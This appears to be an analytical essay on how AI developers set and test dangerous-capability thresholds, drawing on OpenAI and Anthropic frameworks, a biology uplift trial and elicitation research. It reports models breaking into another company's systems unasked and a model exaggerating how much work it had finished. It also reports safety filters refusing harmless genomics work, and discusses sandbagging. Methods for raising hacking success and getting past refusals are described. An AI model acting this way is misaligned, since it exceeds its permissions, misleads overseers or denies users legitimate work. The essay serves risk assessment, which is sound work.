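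Suppose each new model takes over 2 percent of the economic decisions that people still make. After 35 models, people make slightly less than half of them, although no model took over a larger share than its predecessor. Measuring from a fixed baseline, which deals with small gains in biological uplift, would reveal the total change. But it wouldn't show why the threshold should be 50 percent rather than 30 or 70.

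Defenders of capability thresholds can argue that slow harms don't need an advance trigger, because people can see them coming and correct them with ordinary laws. OpenAI's criteria partly reflect this view by excluding harm that is both gradual and possible to remedy. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that gradual disempowerment may have no remedy, because the institutions that would have to correct it are losing their reasons to do so. Even if so, gradual disempowerment would fail OpenAI's requirement that evaluations be able to measure the danger, since no test of a single model can measure how much influence people have over their governments.

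The likelihood of this outcome is uncertain. The argument for it rests on incentives, with little direct evidence so far, and someone who expects citizens to use AI to defend their own interests may reject it. If the argument is right, the useful measurements are of society, such as the share of income that goes to workers or the share of public revenue that comes from AI. A government could tie a trigger to figures like these, but such a trigger would be of little use to an AI company, because its own models might account for only a small part of the change and stopping them wouldn't reverse it.

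### What a model tends to do

For some harms, what matters is whether a model will act, as well as whether it can. Let *a* be the chance that a model succeeds at a harmful act if it tries, *t* the chance that it tries during a task that nobody meant to be harmful, and *n* the number of tasks. The expected number of successful harmful acts is

*nta*.

Capability evaluations measure *a*, the chance that a model succeeds at a harmful act if it tries. This is the right quantity for misuse, where a malicious person decides to make the attempt. When nobody intends harm, the model's tendency to try, *t*, matters just as much. If a new model's chance of success doubles from 10 to 20 percent, while its tendency to try rises from one task in a million to one in 10,000, harmful acts become 200 times as frequent, but a capability test detects only the doubling.

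In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, although nobody had asked them to. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates High for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept it below Critical because in testing the model couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. In August, OpenAI said it had rated its previous models, including Sol, High rather than Critical, but it didn't name the second model.

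Critics argue that the rating was wrong. In Beatrice Nolan's *Fortune* article (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog Midas Project both conclude that the incident appears to meet the written definition of Critical. Johnson concedes that this is open to dispute because the definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions on the point. If the critics are right, the definition covered this level of ability and the tests or the rating were at fault. If OpenAI is right, a model can cause this kind of harm while still below the top threshold.

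Either way, ability explains only part of what happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. It treats the model's choice to do so as a separate and very important matter. OpenAI had some evidence about that too. Its system card reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had requested, though it rarely did so. None of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework depended on that tendency.

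The framework does include some protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against this before large-scale use inside the company. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that this model hadn't shown it. On this reading, the safeguards depend on a second ability, which OpenAI lists only as a Research Category, an area it studies but for which it has not set High and Critical levels.

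The best argument for capability thresholds is that ability sets an upper limit on this kind of harm. A model that can't break into a company won't do so, whatever its tendencies, and a developer can be cautious by assuming that any model with the ability will use it. This works while models are weak. Once every frontier model has the ability, the threshold no longer separates well-behaved models from the others, and the developer needs evidence about *t*.

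That evidence takes a lot of testing to gather when the behaviour is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure. Even then, the model could misbehave up to a hundred times in a million tasks. The test tasks must also resemble real ones, and the model must behave as it would when nobody is testing it.

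Evidence of a model's ability can determine how closely a developer must watch its behaviour. OpenAI moved in this direction after the incident, when it also paused some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. The company now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that it needs to go beyond its current framework. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats harmful action by a misaligned model as a separate path to harm, which needs no malicious user and can occur during internal development.

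### Harm that depends on scale or interaction

The number of tasks, *n*, can change greatly while the model stays the same. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had the model write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations and estimated how often they would break OpenAI's rules. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, which would be 86,000 over a billion replies, before any filters that might block them. These violations are far from catastrophic, but the same multiplication applies to more serious harms. A capability test before release gives the same result whether the developer expects a thousand users or a billion.

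OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in its deployment. Its examples of such changes include releasing the weights and adding major features, but not growth in the number of users. Its automated monitoring catches some thinly spread harm by looking across conversations for unsafe patterns that wouldn't be visible in any single one. But this monitoring covers only OpenAI's own services.

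Dangers that arise from interaction between systems can be harder to foresee. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, after automated trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another. Testing each program separately for the ability to crash a market would probably have found nothing. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. This trigger depends on the state of the market, so it works even if nobody knows which programs are responsible.

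Similar triggers could cover AI. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its AI Act treats a model's number of users as one sign of systemic risk. A rule based on user numbers is easy to apply, but it would catch many harmless services and wouldn't measure how different companies' models affect one another. A market pause is more precise because an exchange can see every trade and stop them all. Few places where AI agents interact have an operator with that much information and control.

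### The case of persuasion

OpenAI's handling of persuasion illustrates several of these problems. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. A model would reach the Critical level if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content, and that the risks of persuasion don't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

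In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the ability. He shows how serious it could become by pointing to the old Critical threshold, at which a model could talk people into almost anything. A society exposed to such a model would have trouble organising the response OpenAI was counting on.

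Tracking the ability would at least be feasible, because persuasion is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can test it directly in a randomised trial, which they cannot do for a biological attack. A model argues with some volunteers and not with others, and the researchers compare how far each group's opinions move.

The harm to an election, though, depends on how many voters are reached as well as how far each one is moved. To use invented figures, suppose an openly persuasive conversation moves a voter's opinion by 20 points, and 1 percent of voters have one. The average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. If every voter uses a chatbot that covertly moves them by 1 point, the average shift is five times as large and could decide a close election. A change of opinion doesn't always change a vote, and the operator would have to push everyone in the same direction. If the chatbot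 argued against whatever each user believed, its effects on an evenly divided issue would largely cancel out. Still, a threshold based on the effect of one conversation would rate the first case as more dangerous, even though the second could do more harm to the election.

This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion fits poorly among dangers defined by a model's ability, but it doesn't justify dropping persuasion from the framework. In the same revision, OpenAI created Research Categories for abilities that don't meet its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and persuasion seems to match that description. One of these categories, long-range autonomy, already covers part of persuasion, since its definition includes deceiving people when a cyberattack requires it. Making political persuasion a Research Category would have committed OpenAI to developing threat models and better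 measurements, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible, without requiring a threshold that nobody yet knows how to set.

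## Deciding from test results whether a model has crossed the line

When a danger depends on what a model can do, the developer has to decide from test scores whether the model has crossed the threshold. At first, developers did this mostly by showing that their models failed tests that any dangerous model would pass.

### Ruling a danger out

In a rule-out argument, a model's failure on a test is evidence that it hasn't crossed the threshold. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about growing viruses presumably can't coach a beginner through growing one. The test can be quick and inexpensive, and it doesn't have to closely resemble the dangerous task as long as it measures an ability that the task requires.

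Passing a test of textbook questions doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, since many students can answer such questions but would fail in the laboratory. But the developer can no longer use the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold, and needs a harder one.

Anthropic's recent models have largely reached this point in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes tests of one of them. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. On two long tasks about obtaining a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 level that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

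Mythos 5.1 did badly on a third test, which asks for DNA designs that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even Anthropic's "low concern" mark requires all ten. That result could have supported a rule-out argument, but Anthropic doubts the grading, which may reject some designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test. The results of the tests it still relies on are no longer reassuring.

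### The hardest tests anyone could run

Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024, so he wanted each threshold paired with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the test might require a model to guide an amateur through all of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyberattacks, specialists like those in a mid-sized state programme could use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to it.

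A limit eval is useful even before anyone runs it. Once it is written down, a team can identify abilities a model needs to pass it and build easier-to-run tests of those abilities. A model that fails one of these tests would presumably fail the limit eval too. The written eval also defines what the team is trying to rule out, whereas a phrase like "meaningful assistance" leaves each tester to decide what it means.

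But a model that passes a limit eval may still not be dangerous. Karnofsky points out that there is always a gap between success in a controlled setting and a real increase in risk. In the Nth Country Experiment, one of his precedents, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They produced a credible design, but the experiment did not show whether a country with such people could obtain the plutonium and build the bomb. Similarly, a volunteer in a biology trial has a stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker has to buy materials without attracting attention.

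So Karnofsky's advice to act as though such a model may well be over the threshold is a rule for deciding under uncertainty. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and people who distrust the rule can reasonably keep asking for evidence.

### The zone of ambiguity

Models now pass the easy tests, but few people have run the hard ones, so for some models the evidence doesn't show whether they have crossed the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, which explains Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy, calls this the "zone of ambiguity." Anthropic's models had passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

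Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a recognisable event, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Models clearly approached thresholds, but no one could tell whether they had passed them. Although Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, it concluded that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

It attributes this mostly to the immature science of evaluation, but some of the ambiguity probably comes from the thresholds' vague wording, which better tests can't fix.

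Slower and more realistic tests should narrow the range of ambiguous results. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial for this purpose but found its results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial published that same month, shows how much a realistic test can establish. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

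Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received training in the techniques, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

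The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

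The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 700 participants to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

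The other results suggest that, for these models and these people, a modest benefit from AI is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than of the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. Its estimate of the success rate on a typical task with AI was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

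The trial is less informative about Karnofsky's threshold, a total chance of success above 10 percent. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95 percent interval for the success rate of about 2 to 13 percent, so even a trial this size can't show whether the rate was above 10 percent. The tasks were also probably easier than a real attack, because participants didn't have to acquire materials or join the steps into one project.

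A null result on mid-2025 models shows little directly about later ones. If those models had greatly helped novices, the finding would also apply to newer models, which are presumably at least as helpful. A slow trial that finds little help gives only temporary reassurance, because later models may help more, and the models in this trial were already at least six months old when it appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

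The reasons participants failed may stay useful for longer than the trial's null result. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A developer can check fairly quickly whether a new model still makes the same mistakes. If it doesn't, the null result should count for less.

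### How Anthropic judged its models in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon.

The company doesn't claim to know whether its models have reached CB-1. It wrote that this is difficult to say with full confidence for Mythos 5.1, and it treats the model as having crossed the threshold because it had already treated weaker models that way. For CB-2, it still has to reach a verdict, and it relies heavily on human judgement to do so.

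Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because a few experts can disagree this much about one model, a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that their capabilities differ.

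In a second exercise, five teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, though, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift the way a randomised trial does.

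Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because the model rarely had new ideas, went along with poor questions, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and wrote laboratory plans that nobody could carry out with the resources available. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), the company reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses.

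This is another rule-out argument, but it relies on expert judgement instead of a failed test. Replacing a rare expert requires originality and good judgement, which the model lacks. The argument is weakest in assuming that a dangerous team would need the model to supply those qualities. People could supply some of them, and Anthropic found that better prompting and tools partly corrected the model's failings. Anthropic also tested a version without refusal training, which it suspects has worse judgement than the final model.

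The definition of CB-2 had also changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, written in spring 2026, Mowshowitz objected that the threshold used to cover significant help to threat actors in general and now covered only replacing the scarce experts. He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, yet Anthropic had described the change as a clarification in that model's system card. The change may affect the verdict, because an assistant that saves weapons experts meaningful time could plausibly count as significant help under the old wording but doesn't meet the new one.

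For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran larger exercises and again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 and 14 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

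Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without specifying what number would have counted as crossing the threshold. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failings, suddenly increasing what people can do with them, and he isn't convinced that these methods would catch the jump in advance. Comparing each model with the last one works well while progress is gradual, but it is poorly suited to a jump that comes from a new way of using a model, because that could happen after testing ends.

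Anthropic put expanded biology safeguards on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 even though it had judged all three to be below CB-2. This makes it less dependent on that judgment, because some protection is already in place if the judgment turns out to be wrong.

### Judging whether AI has sped up AI research

Automated AI research is even harder to test for, because the threshold concerns a whole company's work. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic counted the threshold as met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically accelerated progress. The company considers a sustained doubling of the pace of progress dramatic.

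Anthropic's main evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its staff comes from their experience with the model. Staff used it in their daily work for a period before release and found that it wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and ignored instructions. Anthropic also has an internal test, CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at some past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored less, so the test can still be used to rule out replacement. Most of the company's older automated tests in this area can't, because recent models beat the best human results on them, and Anthropic has stopped running them on new models.

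Acceleration can't be tested on a single model, so evaluators ask staff how much AI helps them, or look at how quickly successive models improve. Surveys are cheap and draw on people who know the work, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers believed afterwards that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. In the laboratory trial, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it grew less confident that it helped.

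Even an accurate survey wouldn't reveal the pace of research. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that four times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Waiting for computing time to run an experiment would reduce the gain further. A company could therefore report enormous gains in coding and still be well short of doubling its progress. But someone who dismissed the gains as confined to coding could miss the moment when AI takes over the rest of the work.

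METR, an outside group, has now attempted a fuller estimate. Its staff studied Anthropic's benchmark results, computing use, staffing and employee surveys for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's main measure was an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

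These figures are almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, so whether it has been crossed depends on how one reads it. If 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7, which is under 2. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's July policy as requiring that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on that reading. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

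The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Anthropic argued in September that Mythos Preview had produced a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration until enough later models exist. Uncertainty in the scores makes this harder. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the index and Opus 5 scored 160.7, but the interval around each is about ten points wide.

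Anthropic was less certain than it appeared. In August it said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, which Mowshowitz disputes.

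Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### Why the same test reassures less over time

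All these verdicts combine a test result with a prior view of how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test clears 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so about 2 percent of cleared models are dangerous. If 500 are dangerous, the test clears 100 dangerous models and 450 safe ones, so about 18 percent of cleared models are dangerous.

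| Chance of danger before the test | After the test clears the model | After the test flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 47% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% |
| 80% | 47% | 97% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. As models approach the threshold, the prior chance of danger rises, so a model with a clean result is more likely to be dangerous anyway. When danger is unlikely, most alarms are false.

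If, as before, the safeguards would avert ten times as much harm as they cost, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If that chance is below about 1.4 percent before the test, it stays under 10 percent even after an alarm. If it starts above one third, it stays over 10 percent even after a clean result. The test should therefore affect the decision only when the chance starts between those two figures. Above one third, the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result, unless it can find a better test.

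Running several tests helps if they make different mistakes. If a model starts with a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, two independent clean results would lower that to about 5 percent. But tests that rely on similar questions, or on the same effort to draw out a model's abilities, will tend to miss the same dangerous models. Nobody knows a real test's error rates either, because nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous to measure them on.

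The prior is a matter of judgement too. A developer that wants to release a model can choose a low prior and treat a clean result as decisive. This would be harder to do quietly if developers had to publish their prior before testing, along with the result that would change their decision.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

The arithmetic supports treating a model as dangerous when tests can't rule the danger out, if the model was fairly likely to be dangerous before testing and the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as its *System card* (2025) explains. It later judged that it had put the required safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Waiting for proof could have meant waiting for an attack, or for a long trial to finish while customers used the model.

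The burden falls largely on people with harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Rob Patro, who maintains widely used genomics software, asked it to help rewrite one of his programs in another programming language. The model's safety filter immediately rejected the request and offered to pass it to an older model (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The refusals may still be concentrated among biologists and security researchers, who have some of the most valuable uses for the model.

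A developer can reduce this burden without changing its verdict on the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut this large suggests that many of the earlier refusals had added little safety.

The precautionary rule has another drawback, which better filters can't fix. If a developer can't rule out danger in one model, it probably can't do so for any stronger successor. The trigger then stays on and no longer distinguishes between models. This is tolerable when the response is a filter that a company can keep refining, but if the response were a halt, the rule would stop every later frontier model until someone devised a test that could clear one.

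## Why tests can understate what a model can do

A model that fails a hacking task in a test may still be able to do it, because the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, while ruling out an ability requires an upper bound. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

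A model might also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a Research Category. Testers can measure the other causes of the gap because those causes come from the testers' choices.

### Prompts and agent software

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker with very little money could improve a model. They tested a small open model on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt per puzzle, it solved 58 percent on average. They raised this to over 80 percent using less than $36 of computing. The most effective method was to have the model revise its own prompt after each failure.

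Part of that gain came from extra attempts, since the baseline allowed only one, but revising the prompt also worked better than retrying the old one. The result applies best to attacks that someone can rehearse, such as finding a flaw in a copy of a program, and less well to attacks such as guessing a password on a login page that locks after a few wrong tries.

Testers also choose the agent software, the program around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. Having such software matters a lot. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, found that models often fail tasks without tools but succeed at the same tasks with them, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities.

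Polishing the software seems to matter much less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple software with commercial coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic's product beat METR's software in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples and OpenAI's did so in only 14.5 percent, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR's researcher suggests that the products suit work in which a person checks in often, while the tests had the models work alone.

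### Computing time on each problem

Models read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that this cap can greatly change the result. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments, run with the security company Irregular, in which recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

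A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon at 80 percent reliability. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite as of May took a human expert 12 hours. But the increase makes sense, because AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the tasks a threshold is about. For example, no model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

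The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in half of the attempts it had feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own points.

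| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

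The small gains in software are weak evidence about larger increases, because the usual budgets were already high and the researchers less than doubled them. METR's experiment adds some evidence, since quadrupling the budget of one model with Anthropic's coding product barely changed its time horizon. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

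AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 9.3 points when they received no feedback and 25.2 when they learned whether each answer was right. A hacker gets this kind of feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn that a step has failed. Testing with a small token budget therefore probably understates a model's danger less in biology than in cybersecurity.

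### Further training and refusals

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can also raise a model's score. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 33 records of its own successful attempts, and it then solved more of the test puzzles than before. When they trained on the same records for longer, its attempts became less varied, so it gained less from trying many times.

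OpenAI ran a much stronger version of this test before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They rewarded it for completing tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and for solving hacking puzzles. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model whose weights hadn't been released. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold in both areas. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside. Fine-tuning can therefore narrow the gap between a test score and a model's full ability, but it doesn't make every model dangerous.

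OpenAI matches the test to the access it expects attackers to have and fine-tunes a model if it plans to release the weights. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but someone who steals the weights can do training that the testers left out.

Refusals also lower scores, because tests usually count a refused task as a failure. If a model could solve 40 percent of the tasks but refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty, it scores 30 percent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, mostly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works. A few repeat attempts got past the refusals. OpenAI avoids the problem by testing a version of its model that almost never refuses, but such a version may have worse judgement, as Anthropic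 suspected of its own.

### How a cleared model can cross the line later

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a common unit for improvements made after the initial training. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing *C* and then improve it with some technique. If a model without the technique would need *C*′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

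*C*′/*C*.

Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results, without running experiments of their own, that most techniques for improving a trained model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. For example, a small model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching the small model to use the tools took about 0.1 percent of the compute used in its original training. Such a gain usually applies to one kind of task, so it doesn't make the model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues also have little confidence in any single estimate.

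Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same measure to models trained to reason step by step before answering. Its central estimate is a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute, with a range from 1 to 100. About half of the gain came from the extra training and half from thinking for longer. Reasoning improved scores on about 90 percent of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, whereas most earlier techniques had helped with a narrow set of tasks. The estimate of the gain depends on guesses about which models share a common base, and it could easily be off by several times. If it is roughly right, developers achieved the gain with probably less than 20 percent more training compute.

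A trigger that tests a model only at release will miss gains of this kind, and some of them don't even require changing the weights. Suppose a policy requires strong safeguards once a model solves 20 percent of a set of hard hacking tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, the success rate in percent with a budget of *b* million tokens is

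5 + 5.4 log₂(*b*/2).

With 2 million tokens per attempt, the model scores 5 percent, and the developer clears it. Its score passes the cutoff at about 14 million tokens and reaches 23 percent at 20 million. At the price AISI reports for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly $85 per 100 million tokens, the larger budget raises the cost of an attempt from $1.70 to $17. An attacker with the $50,000 that Karnofsky imagined could afford nearly 3,000 attempts at $17 each.

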